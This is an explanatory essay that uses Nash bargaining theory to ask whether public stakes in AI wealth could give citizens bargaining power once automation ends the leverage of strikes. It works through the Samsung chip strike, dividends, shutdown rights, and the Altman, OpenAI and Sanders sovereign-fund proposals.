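# Public Ownership Stakes in AI as a Source of Bargaining Power

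## Bargaining, disagreement payoffs and the value of work

Public ownership stakes in AI are claims on the wealth that artificial intelligence produces, held by ordinary people or by a government or fund acting for them. Proposals include equal yearly cash payments, personal shareholdings and personal quotas of computing time. The usual argument for such stakes is that people will need another source of income if machines take over paid work. A different argument is that stakes would give people bargaining power, because someone whose income continues during a dispute can hold out for better terms instead of having to accept what is offered.

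In a hypothetical country, AI systems and robots do nearly all the work. A few companies and a ministry, here called the AI controllers, direct those systems and the machines they run on. The country's output is worth 100 a year, and the controllers and the public must settle how to divide it. In an earlier economy, the public could have wiped out most of that output by refusing to work. Here, the controllers would lose almost nothing in a general strike, because the machines would keep running. The question is whether a public stake, meaning any claim on AI wealth held by or for the general population, could give the public the bargaining power that the ability to strike once did.

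### Nash's bargaining problem

The standard model of such a dispute comes from the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) lists negotiation between an employer and a labour union among the situations its theory covers. The model consists of two parties, the payoffs they can reach together, and the payoff each receives if talks fail, which economists call the disagreement payoff or threat point. The surplus is what the parties produce by agreeing, minus the sum of their disagreement payoffs.

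Nash assumed two idealised bargainers who are highly rational, fully know each other's preferences and bargain with equal skill. He then set conditions for the outcome. The parties should not settle on one deal if another would leave both better off. Removing options they would not have chosen anyway should not change the result. If the situation is the same for both sides, both should gain equally. The only outcome that meets all these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains.

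With money the result becomes very simple. Let *Y* be the sum to divide, *d*ₚ the public's disagreement payoff, *d*꜀ the controllers', and *x* the amount the public receives. Nash's solution picks the *x* that maximises

(*x* − *d*ₚ) × (*Y* − *x* − *d*꜀).

The two brackets always add up to the surplus, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. So

*x* = *d*ₚ + ½(*Y* − *d*ₚ − *d*꜀).

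Each side receives its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. This rule holds as long as the value of an extra dollar to each party stays about the same across the range under discussion.

Suppose a factory's workers and owner are in a wage dispute. The factory earns 100 a day when they cooperate. During a stoppage, the workers collect 30 a day from a strike fund and casual jobs, and the owner makes 10 by selling off stock. Cooperating creates a surplus of 60. If they split it equally, the workers get 30 + 30 = 60 and the owner gets 10 + 30 = 40. The owner then buys machines that can run part of the plant, and later nearly all of it, without workers.

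| Owner's takings in a stoppage | Surplus from agreeing | Workers get | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no automation) | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 (partial automation) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 90 (near-full automation) | none | 30 | 90 |

The workers have the same skills and strike fund in every row, but their pay falls because the owner's disagreement payoff rises. Once that payoff passes 70, there is nothing left to bargain over, and the workers get only what they could get on their own. The public in the fully automated country is in the same position as the workers in the bottom row, and if it has no savings, land or shares, its own disagreement payoff is close to zero.

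The assumption of an equal split is less secure than the rest of the formula. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that Nash and the economist Ariel Rubinstein gave different justifications for a 50-50 split, and adds a third, in which each player chooses how tough to be and toughness raises the risk of breakdown. In his model, the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share. Households that cannot miss a month's rent would presumably get less than half when bargaining with companies that have large reserves. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining with the AI itself, and finds that as the AI's weight in the bargain approaches its maximum, the human side receives only its disagreement payoff or a minimum fixed in advance, whichever is larger. The public's disagreement payoff therefore matters more as its bargaining power falls.

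Nash's first paper also assumed that neither side could affect the other's well-being without consent. A strike fits that assumption because the strikers only withhold their work, but sabotage and freezing the strikers' bank accounts violate it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases involving threats, so that the disagreement payoffs depend on what each party threatens to do. It still assumed that the parties can enforce whatever they agree, which matters a good deal here.

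### What withholding has been worth

A dispute at Samsung Electronics in May 2026 illustrates the top row of the table within the AI supply chain. Samsung makes memory chips that AI data centres need and cannot easily get elsewhere. *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company* (Liu and Seo, 2026) reported that more than 48,000 of its employees, nearly 40% of its Korean workforce, threatened to strike for 18 days. The unions wanted 15% of operating profit for bonuses. Hours before the deadline, they won a tentative deal that removed the cap on bonuses and set aside 10.5% of profits for the semiconductor division's staff.

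Estimates of what a strike would have cost Samsung are useful because disagreement payoffs usually can't be observed. Analysts quoted by Thubron (2026), in *Samsung offered chip workers a $340,000 bonus to avoid a strike*, put the direct losses from a full strike at $6.9 billion to $11.7 billion. The bonus pool was larger, at about $26.6 billion according to the Russian-language outlet The Insider, in *Samsung под угрозой общей забастовки работников выплатит сотрудникам полупроводникового подразделения бонусы*. It was made up of 10.5% of operating profit in shares and 1.5% in cash. However, Samsung had already offered 10%, according to Thubron, and if both percentages refer to the same profit, the increase was worth roughly $4.4 billion in the first year. Samsung also had reason to settle because a strike would have had indirect costs, such as delayed shipments, and because staff were leaving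 for SK Hynix, a rival that already shared 10% of its profit and whose job offers formed part of the workers' disagreement payoff.

Samsung's chip workers had the most leverage in the settlement because their absence would have stopped the chip lines. Employees in the phone and appliance divisions had much less, and a smaller consumer-electronics union withdrew from the joint strike. The chip workers used their power to withhold labour, while they had it, to acquire property. They took most of their gain as shares, under a scheme that, according to The Insider, will run for at least ten years if the company meets its targets.

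By July the demands had spread to carmakers and heavy industry (The Straits Times, *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea*, 2026), and unions were asking for protection against AI as well as a share of profits.

Citizens have had similar leverage over governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence without a sudden takeover, lists labour, taxes and military service as things states have needed from their populations. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, it argues that this need pushed rulers towards providing schooling and wider political rights. Tax collection depends on most people complying without force. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, so a government takes a risk when it mistreats the families they come from. Oil states are the standard contrast, because a government that lives on oil revenue needs little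 from most of its people and can buy the loyalty of the elites and officers it does need.

Automation could weaken the public's bargaining power. If AI companies generate most of the output, they also generate most of the tax revenue. Autonomous weapons and cheap surveillance reduce the number of people whose refusal to cooperate would matter. Huang and Manning's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* reverses the old American slogan to warn of "no representation without taxation".

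*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) estimates the fiscal part of this for the 27 countries of the European Union, which tax wages more heavily than capital. In its benchmark case, automation raises value added by 12% and shifts income towards capital. The public deficit then widens by nearly one percentage point of value added if public services grow along with demand, but shrinks by 1.5 points if governments hold services fixed in real terms. The second result is more troubling for citizens, because it means a government can improve its finances by not expanding services. The benchmark leaves out job losses, which would further reduce wage tax revenue and increase benefit spending.

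Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence, defined as the ability to do every kind of economically valuable work with enough computing power. In the model, growth stalls without bottleneck work, such as energy production and logistics, but not without supplementary work, such as live performance or hospitality. Machines eventually do all bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them, and people may continue to do some supplementary work. No wage can exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker, so labour's share of national income tends to zero as computing power grows.

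In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. People could be better paid than today and still have no leverage, because their stopping work would reduce total output by only a tiny fraction. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped work now, the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI economy "we would not be missed".

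By his own figures, this point seems some way off. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, citing a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at no less than 10¹⁵. Several billion brains would still have thousands of times the capacity of the machines. But operations per second are a crude guide to who can do which job, and leverage can disappear in particular industries long before it disappears overall.

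The personal essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* makes the same distinction between having a job and having leverage over others. It notes that nothing would happen if every podcaster went on strike. It argues that to have power, a group needs both material leverage, from work or violence, and the ability to act together. Nash's model assumes the second condition because it treats each side as a single person. A stake that strengthened millions of citizens individually would not by itself make them act together. The essay also concedes that countries have moved from manufacturing to services without becoming less democratic, which weakens its case. The reply that a few truck drivers and dockers still protect everyone else is hard to test until they too are replaced.

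Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to groups whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly. Governments keep paying pensioners even though pensioners cannot strike. This is evidence against the claim that people without useful labour must end up with nothing. It is weaker evidence about a whole population in that position, because pensioners vote in countries where the state still depends on other people's work and taxes.

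The Economic Policy Institute (2026), an American think tank, instead attributes the problem to excess employer power and recommends easier union organising, better social insurance and low unemployment. The Samsung evidence suggests this is sound advice for now. Jobs elsewhere and decent benefits raise what workers get if talks fail, and unions let them withhold their labour together. But none of these measures lowers what the owner earns without the workers (the first column of the table), which automation raises.

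### The proposed stakes, in order of control

Trammell and Ho, of the research institute Epoch AI, rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives to citizens. Their ranking depends on the difference between a right to an asset's income and a control right, which is the power to decide how the asset is used. They rank voluntary giving by robot owners lowest, and they know of nobody who proposes to rely on it.

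The next category is cash income, which includes universal basic income and the citizens' dividend, a regular and equal payment to every citizen from taxes or from publicly owned assets. Recipients control the money but not the taxes or assets that fund it. Citizens still elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies, but those politicians can do so only for companies that do business in the country.

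A public wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds shares or other assets for the population. Its shares give the state a vote in the company and a right to dividends that continues if the company moves abroad. Some funds, such as Alaska's, pay citizens directly, while Norway's pays for public services.

Universal basic capital gives each person income-earning assets of their own. When the assets are shares, it is called universal basic equity, and citizens receive the dividends and votes directly, not through the government. This matters to anyone who shares the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a state gains leverage over its citizens by distributing everyone's income.

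Trammell and Ho place universal basic capital with kill switches at the top of the scale. Citizens would own actual equipment, fitted with a device that lets them shut it down. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish, but they include it to show what tangible control over capital would look like at its limit. They compare using the switches to a strike, because people would shut off some capital as they once withheld their labour.

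This order has exceptions. A fund that votes a large block of shares may steer a company better than millions of small holders can, as Trammell and Ho acknowledge, and universal basic capital in non-voting shares gives its holders almost no control. People who receive a cash income could also save it to buy voting shares.

A compute claim, which is a right to use, rent out or sell a set amount of AI computing power, belongs beside this scale. Huang and Manning mention a version in which governments treat computing power as a public utility and give every citizen a basic allocation. The holder gets no vote in any company but can decide how some of the computing power is used, which an ordinary shareholder cannot. In an economy like Restrepo's, where nearly all income flows to computing power, the holder would also have a claim on the asset that earns that income. However, the machines would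 normally be in someone else's data centre.

A law, a contract or a gift has to create each of these stakes, whereas the capacity to work comes with the person. Governments have banned strikes and forced people to labour, but even a forced worker can work slowly or badly, and a skilled worker who leaves takes the skill along. Automation can make that capacity worthless to an employer without taking it away from anyone. A share or a compute quota may be worth a great deal, but it can be taken away because it exists as an entry in a register that other people keep. Trammell and Ho say that the technical means of control "won't come by default or for free", and the same is true of the legal means.

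## How an ownership claim changes the bargain

In the hypothetical country, the AI controllers and the public together produce 100 a year. Suppose the controllers could produce 90 without the public's cooperation, and the public could produce nothing without the machines. Cooperation might add the other 10 by filling the few jobs that still need people and by removing the need to guard data centres against an angry population. The surplus from cooperation is 100 − 90 − 0 = 10. The two sides split it equally, so the public gets 5 and the controllers get 90 + 5 = 95.

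### A share of output during a dispute

An ownership claim entitles the public to a share *s* of whatever the controllers produce during a dispute. The controllers may refuse to pay it, so the model includes an enforcement probability *p*, the chance that they honour the claim during the dispute. *p* depends on politics, and the model takes it as given.

On average, the public receives 90*ps* in a dispute and the controllers keep 90 − 90*ps*. These still add up to 90, so the surplus from agreeing is still 10. Under Nash's rule, the public therefore gets

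*x* = 90*ps* + ½(100 − 90) = 90*ps* + 5.

| Public's share of output (*s*) | Controllers always pay (*p* = 1) | Controllers pay one time in five (*p* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 50 | 14 |

The stake raises the public's disagreement payoff and lowers the controllers' by the same amount, so it is worth more to the public than equal help from elsewhere. If a foreign charity paid the public 4 a year for as long as the dispute lasted, the public would get 4 + ½(100 − 90 − 4) = 7. If the 4 came out of the controllers' output, as it would with a stake, the public would get 4 + ½(100 − 86 − 4) = 9.

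However, the public's half of the surplus is 5 in every cell of the table, so the stake adds exactly what it would pay in a dispute. It helps the public in the bargain because the controllers can no longer threaten to leave the public with nothing. The public would still get 90*ps* if the controllers held every advantage in the negotiations, and 90*ps* + 10 if it held every advantage itself. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* derives a similar ceiling for people with no stake, showing that competition among AI systems for human partners raises the human share only up to the value that human cooperation adds.

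All of this depends on the stake paying out during the dispute. Suppose the public owns 5% of the AI companies, but their boards can suspend dividends whenever talks fail. The public's disagreement payoff is then zero, and it gets 5 in total. After an agreement, its dividends are 5% of 100, which accounts for the full 5. If it owned 50% on the same terms, its dividends would be 50, but the controllers would take back 45 through household taxes, higher prices or cuts to public services, leaving the public with the same 5.

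Even if a law prevented the controllers from taking the stake back, they would keep 50 by honouring the shares and 90 by starting a dispute, so they would start one. A stake that lapses in a dispute cannot give the public more than the 10 that its cooperation adds.

That 10 could also disappear if the machines eventually do everything. An agreement would then yield only the 90 that the controllers could produce alone, so there would be no surplus to share and the public would get 90*ps*. With a 5% stake, this is 4.5 if the controllers always pay and 0.9 if they pay one time in five.

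### The power to stop production

*Human-AI Mutualism* identifies two sources of human leverage. The AI depends on what people supply, and people can impose losses on it if bargaining fails. If AI remains a tool, the same analysis applies to the people who control it. The power to shut down machines is an example of the second source, and it can raise the public's payoff even if no one receives a dividend.

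Suppose the public owns no shares but can stop one fifth of the controllers' output. In a dispute, the controllers would make 72 instead of 90. The surplus from agreeing rises to 28, and the public gets half of it, or 14. If the public succeeds in stopping the output only one time in five, the controllers can expect to make 0.2 × 72 + 0.8 × 90 = 86.4 in a dispute, and the public gets 6.8.

Stopping a unit of output is worth half as much to the public as receiving it, because the controllers lose the unit but nobody gains it. A reliable power to stop 20% of output therefore gives the public the same 14 as a fully honoured 10% stake. Unlike a strike, the power to stop machines stays useful when human cooperation adds nothing. In that case, an agreement yields 90, the controllers would make 72 in a dispute, and the public gets half the difference, which is 9.

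But in that case the controllers are paying 9 a year only to avoid stoppages. They would be better off if the public couldn't cause them, so they have a lasting reason to remove that power. *Human-AI Mutualism* also notes that this kind of leverage shrinks unless the losses people can impose grow as fast as the AI's output. A device that can shut down machines that produce 18 a year can cut an output of 90 by a fifth, but an output of 900 by only a fiftieth. A fixed cash dividend would also shrink relative to output, while a percentage share would grow with it.

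An ownership stake and the power to stop production partly offset each other when the public holds both. With a fully honoured 5% stake and the power to stop a fifth of output, the public would receive 3.6 in a dispute and 17.6 in the final bargain. With a 50% stake, the public already gets 50, and the power to stop production adds nothing because the public would bear half of the loss.

The controllers must also believe that the public would use this power. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, point out that Nash's results about threats hold only if the parties commit in advance to carrying out their threats. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, they doubt that people can often make such commitments. An opponent can ignore a threat that would hurt the person making it. If the data centres also run hospitals and the electricity grid, citizens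 might hesitate to shut them down, and the controllers would know it.

### Income during a dispute and the option to leave

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue in *An outside option experiment* that a fallback a party can use only by ending the negotiations has no effect on the deal unless it is worth more than the deal. They call this the outside-option principle. By this principle, it is a mistake to treat such a fallback as a disagreement payoff, as people often do with a job elsewhere or a new life abroad.

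Suppose the public has no stake, and its citizens could emigrate and live on the equivalent of 4. The ordinary bargain already gives the public 5, and the controllers know that nobody will give up 5 to get 4. They can therefore ignore the threat to leave, and the public still gets 5. Entering 4 in Nash's formula as the public's disagreement payoff would wrongly give it 7.

If life abroad were worth 9, the public would leave rather than accept 5, so the controllers would raise their offer, but only to 9. Nash's formula would give 9.5. If life abroad were worth more than 10, the public would leave, because the controllers would not accept less than the 90 they can make alone. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the principle in an experiment and found that it performed well compared with the conventional use of Nash's formula.

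Even a small income during the dispute affects the deal, because it makes waiting easier. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled two parties who take turns making offers, with a delay after each refusal. Neither accepts less than it could get by waiting. When the delays are very short, the split depends on how patient each side is, so a public that discounted the future twice as fast as the controllers would get a third of the surplus of 10 instead of half. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that this kind of bargaining leads to Nash's solution if the disagreement payoffs are chosen correctly. In a strike, according to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, these payoffs are the incomes each side receives while the strike lasts.

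An outside event such as a coup or a war could also end the talks against both sides' wishes. What each side would receive afterwards then counts in proportion to the risk of a breakdown. Suppose both parties discount the future by 5% a year, the talks have a 5% yearly risk of breaking down, and the public would have 4 after a breakdown. Half of the 4 counts as the public's disagreement payoff, so it gets 2 + ½(100 − 90 − 2) = 6. It would get 5 if the 4 were only an exit option, and 7 if it received outside income of 4 throughout the dispute.

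The outside option principle is less secure in theory than this example suggests. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can choose between two buyers. They find that a wide range of prices is possible unless the model restricts how players may respond to past offers. *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* finds several possible outcomes when only one party has an exit option. This would be the case if citizens could emigrate but the controllers had nowhere else to go.

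The timing of payments from a public stake matters as well as their size. Monthly dividends that continued throughout a dispute would give shareholders income while they waited for an agreement. A right to exchange one's shares for a lump sum and leave the scheme would be an exit option, which might not affect the bargain unless the sum were large.

### Control over the asset

Economists have studied how ownership affects bargaining mainly by asking why companies buy their suppliers. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) start from the fact that contracts cannot cover every situation and define ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to make a fixed number of copies and later wants more. If the printer owns the press, he can refuse the second run, so he gets a larger share of the profit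 from it.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership as one power, the power to exclude other people from an asset, and distinguishes it from a claim on the asset's profits. The two often go together, but a company can contract for a share of another company's profits without gaining any control over its machines.

"Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm" illustrates its theory with a luxury yacht. A chef and a skipper can provide a cruise worth 240 to a tycoon, who could easily hire a different skipper. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper has no bargaining power, and the chef and the tycoon get 120 each. If the skipper owns the yacht, the other two cannot sail without his consent, and each of the three gets 80. The skipper's work is equally replaceable in both cases, so his extra bargaining power comes entirely from owning the yacht.

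But the chef must spend 100 in advance to learn the right cuisine. He would do this for a return of 120 but not for 80, so if the skipper owns the yacht, the cruise never happens and the skipper gets nothing. Companies might likewise build fewer data centres if they expected the public to take a large share of the proceeds later. This objection applies to income claims as well as control rights.

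Moore's *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986* applies the same equal split, and the assets each party controls determine its disagreement payoff. Moore credits Bengt Holmström with comparing assets to bargaining chips. These chips are scarce because two parties cannot both control the same asset.

To apply this to AI, suppose the public has rights over data centres that produce a fifth of the controllers' 90. If it has a right only to the profits, it gets 18*p* + 5, which is 23 if the controllers always pay and 8.6 if they pay one time in five. If it can instead lock the controllers out and run the data centres at full output by itself, it would have 18 in a dispute and the controllers would have 72, so the bargain would again give it 23. If it could lock the controllers out but only keep the data centres idle, it would get 14.

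Control is therefore worth no more than a fully reliable right to the profits. The advantage of control is that the controllers can withhold a dividend by doing nothing, but they would have to seize a locked data centre or build another. If the lockout worked only one time in five, and the data centres otherwise kept running for the controllers, the public would get 6.8, less than the 8.6 from an equally unreliable right to profits.

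The controllers' control rights can also weaken a large income claim. With an 80% stake and *p* = 1, the formula gives the public 77 and the controllers 23. But if the controllers still run the machines, they can threaten to switch off everything in a dispute, which would leave both sides with zero. If the public believed the threat, an equal split would give each side 50, despite the public's 80% income claim. The public might not believe it, because the controllers would lose the 18 they could otherwise have kept if they carried it out.

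These results again depend on whether ownership is useful during the talks. In *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, de Meza and Lockwood (1998) find that the results of Grossman, Hart and Moore hold when managers can work elsewhere while they negotiate. If taking another job ends the negotiations, the results can be very different, and it is sometimes better if a manager who has an important investment to make does not own the assets he works with. A data centre would be useful to citizens during a dispute if they could run it for themselves in the meantime, but it would be an exit option if they could use it only after leaving the arrangement.

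The theory also assumes a working legal system. Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership makes an exception for rights that the government or someone else has taken by force. Unlike a printer in an ordinary commercial dispute, the public in the hypothetical country cannot ignore that exception, because one of the controllers it is bargaining with is a ministry.

### Bargaining with an employer

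Supporters of public stakes often say that the stakes would strengthen workers. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz support a bill by US Senator Bernie Sanders that would make the largest AI companies pay a tax in shares, which would go into a public fund. They write that the fund's payments would give young and laid-off workers "added labor market bargaining power". They also argue that the fund's seats on company boards would let the public block harmful decisions. On their account, the payments would help workers bargain with employers, while the board seats would help the public bargain with the AI companies.

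A waiter who receives a dividend from such a fund can hold out longer for a raise, and the restaurant owner can't stop the payments. In the public's dispute with the AI controllers, the controllers themselves owe the dividend, so they could stop paying it when the public needs it, even if it has been reliable enough to help the waiter.

Even for the waiter, a dividend does not automatically raise the wage. Suppose a job produces 100 a day, the employer makes nothing from it while the worker is absent, and the worker has no other income. Nash's rule sets the wage at 50. A dividend of 10 a day arrives whether or not the worker works, so it does not change what the worker gains by agreeing. The wage stays at 50, and the worker is richer only by the dividend.

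The dividend does raise the wage if money matters more to people when they have less of it. Suppose each doubling of income is worth the same to the worker, while the employer values every dollar equally. Nash's solution then gives a wage of about 34 with a dividend of 10 and about 42 with a dividend of 40. A worker with very little other income settles for less because a day without pay is such a hardship.

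Research on strikes supports the idea that income during a dispute matters. In *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, Cramton and Tracy tie the lowest wage that strikers will accept to what they could earn in another job during the strike or, if they cannot find one, to their access to unemployment insurance, welfare or strike pay. Employers prepare for disputes too. *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats* mentions firms that stockpile 30 days of inventory before a strike deadline, arrange help from competitors or plan to hire replacements. AI controllers could similarly build data centres that no public claim covered.

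The evidence on individual wages is less encouraging for supporters of a dividend. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues studied four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria. The standard Nash model predicted that each extra dollar of benefits would raise wages by $0.24 to $0.48. They estimated an increase of less than $0.01 and ruled out anything above $0.03. Wages hardly responded even among low-paid workers, people who had recently been unemployed and people who were changing jobs.

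Hall and Milgrom (2008), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, offer a possible explanation for this result. They argue that a job applicant's only credible threat is to hold out for a better offer, and an employer's is to delay, so the wage depends on how much each side loses from delay and much less on what each would get by ending the negotiation. Unemployment benefits mostly help people after they have left a job, so they resemble an exit option.

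A citizens' dividend would arrive during a strike or a long job search, so it might have more effect than the Austrian benefits did. But workers would keep it after accepting a job, whereas unemployment benefits normally stop, so it might instead have less effect. A dividend seems likely to help people with few savings, and to help strikers more than individuals asking for a raise. The Austrian results are a good reason not to assume a large effect on wages in general.

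Any effect also lasts only while employers need people. In Restrepo's model, the cost of computing power limits wages, and a dividend does not raise that limit. A worker with a secure income could refuse a bad job, which is valuable in itself, but the employer could then give the job to a machine.

### Limits of the model

The formula 90*ps* + 5 is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a one-in-five chance of receiving 45 as equal to a certain 9. Most households would much prefer the certain 9. If quadrupling an income only doubled its value to a household, a one-in-five chance of 45 would be worth as much as a certain 1.8. The table therefore overstates the value of large, unreliable stakes to people who have little else.

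It also keeps *p* the same for every size of stake. The controllers would save 4.5 on a 5% stake and 45 on a 50% stake by withholding payment during a dispute, so they would have ten times as much to gain from breaking the larger promise. A 50% stake honoured one time in ten would give the public 9.5, the same as a 5% stake always honoured.

These figures also assume that total output is fixed, although the yacht example suggests that it might fall if investors expected to lose much of their return. If both the 100 and the 90 shrank in proportion, a fully honoured 50% stake would still give the public half of what remained. Output would have to fall by more than four fifths before the public got less than the 9.5 it would get from a 5% stake at full output. This calculation does not cover whether companies would build the machines at all under those terms.

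AI controllers would probably know much better than citizens how much they could produce alone. Similarly, in Cramton and Tracy's model of strikes, only the firm knows how much its current workforce is worth to it, and the union has to choose its threat without knowing this. AI controllers would also have an incentive to exaggerate how much they could produce alone.

Finally, the model treats the public as one player. *Human-AI Mutualism* finds that if several identical groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. A divided public could therefore lose its 5, though each citizen would still receive any dividend the controllers honoured.

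Adding a third player can remove the model's clear prediction. Binmore and colleagues describe an example by Avner Shaked in which three players take turns proposing how to divide a sum. If the players are patient enough, any division can be a stable outcome. A government that held shares for its citizens and had its own interests would be a third player.

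## Stakes held for the public by governments and companies

When a government or a company holds a stake on the public's behalf, citizens get nothing from it unless the holder passes the income on. The formula 90*ps* + 5 represents every way this could fail with a single number, *p*. The terms of actual proposals give more detail, showing who would own the asset, who would vote the shares, who would decide the payout, who could revoke the arrangement, and what citizens would still receive during a dispute with the AI controllers.

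### Dividends paid from taxes

A citizens' dividend paid from taxes gives citizens no asset, and the owners of the AI companies keep the shares and the votes. The legislature sets the tax and the payment, and a later one can cut either. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described such a scheme in an essay quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a universal basic income.

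In the bargaining model, a 5% tax on the controllers' output works like a 5% shareholding, but a tax gives the public a stronger claim against a company acting alone, even though citizens own no shares. The company's directors can lawfully declare no dividend for years. If the company stops paying its taxes, it breaks the law, and the tax office can seize its bank accounts.

The tax is weaker if the government sides with the company. The legislature can repeal the tax or spend the money on something else without taking any citizen's property. Shares in a government fund have the same weakness, since the government can sell them.

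Companies can also reduce what they owe under a tax on profits by moving the profits abroad. In many countries they can deduct much of what they spend on new data centres from their taxable profits, whereas a shareholder would own part of those data centres.

If the AI companies refused to pay their taxes, a government could borrow to keep paying the dividend. Like the foreign charity's payments, borrowed money would give the public less bargaining power than money from the controllers, and the public would later have to repay it. Lenders would also have good reason not to lend if AI companies supplied most of the tax revenue.

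### Altman's equity fund and OpenAI's proposals

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a tax payable in shares. Companies above a certain size would give 2.5% of their market value each year to an American Equity Fund. Landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in dollars. Every adult citizen would receive dollars and shares each year.

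A tax on market value does not depend on reported profits. A company can also pay it by issuing new shares instead of spending cash. The existing shareholders bear the cost because each then owns a smaller fraction of the company.

The public's stake would grow slowly. If the fund kept every share, it would own 2.5% of each company after one year, about 22% after ten years and half after about 28 years. Altman's fund would own less, because it would pass shares to citizens. In a dispute, the companies could stop handing over new shares, but citizens would still own those they had already received.

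Altman suggested a constitutional amendment to set the tax's allowable range, mainly to stop voters from steadily raising the payments they receive. If the range had a minimum above zero, the amendment would also stop the legislature from abolishing the tax. Without such protection, companies could press for repeal every year while the fund was still small and their bargaining power was growing.

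OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026. AP's *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* describes OpenAI's proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and distribute the returns directly to people, including those who own no investments. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". According to AP, the AI companies have not settled how their plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. OpenAI's proposal is therefore too vague to have a value for *p*.

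In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described reported talks about giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. President Trump had already told reporters that the public could become "a partner" in AI companies. He had also ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but none existed by June 2026, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026).

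Without a fund or a law on payouts, a federal department would presumably own the OpenAI shares and the executive branch would vote them. Those votes would have little effect because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company. Any dividends would go into the general budget, and a later administration might sell the shares. In a dispute, citizens would receive only what Congress chose to spend on them.

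### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, with voting rights. According to Roll Call, he argued that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. In his newspaper article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he wrote that the government would also have equal representation on each company's board.

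The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make each company issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, and a founder who owned 20% of the company would then own 10%. Whenever the company later issued shares, it would owe the Treasury an equal number. A company that handed over too few shares would owe a 60% stake instead of 50%.

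The levy would apply to any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part. Moving the headquarters abroad would usually not avoid the levy if the old shareholders kept more than half of the company or people in the United States still ran it.

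**Votes.** The new shares would have to match the company's existing ones class by class. This matters because technology founders often own special shares that carry most of the votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The ordinary Class A shares carry the other 49.9%.

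If the Treasury received half of the Class A shares and nothing else, it would have about 25% of the votes. Under the bill, it would also receive a second Class F share, giving it half of all votes. It would presumably receive half of the Class T shares as well. These belong to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, who use them to elect a majority of the board. It is unclear how the trust and the government would fill those seats if they disagreed.

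With exactly half the votes, the government could block any proposal that needs a shareholder majority, but it could not pass one if every other shareholder opposed it. Many small shareholders don't vote, so the government would usually win unless one owner held most of the other half.

Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the shares would belong to a trust fund in the Treasury, and a seven-person commission would vote them. The President would appoint the commissioners to five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader for four seats and by the Speaker of the House for the other three. For five of the seats, they would have to consult the senior minority-party member of a committee, but they could ignore the advice. A summary of the bill calls these lists bipartisan, but the only firm protection for the minority is that no more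 than four commissioners may belong to the same party.

The President could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The same wording protects members of the Federal Trade Commission, but President Trump dismissed two of them in 2025.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it placed on company boards could put these goals ahead of shareholders' financial interests, and no one could sue them for doing so. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months.

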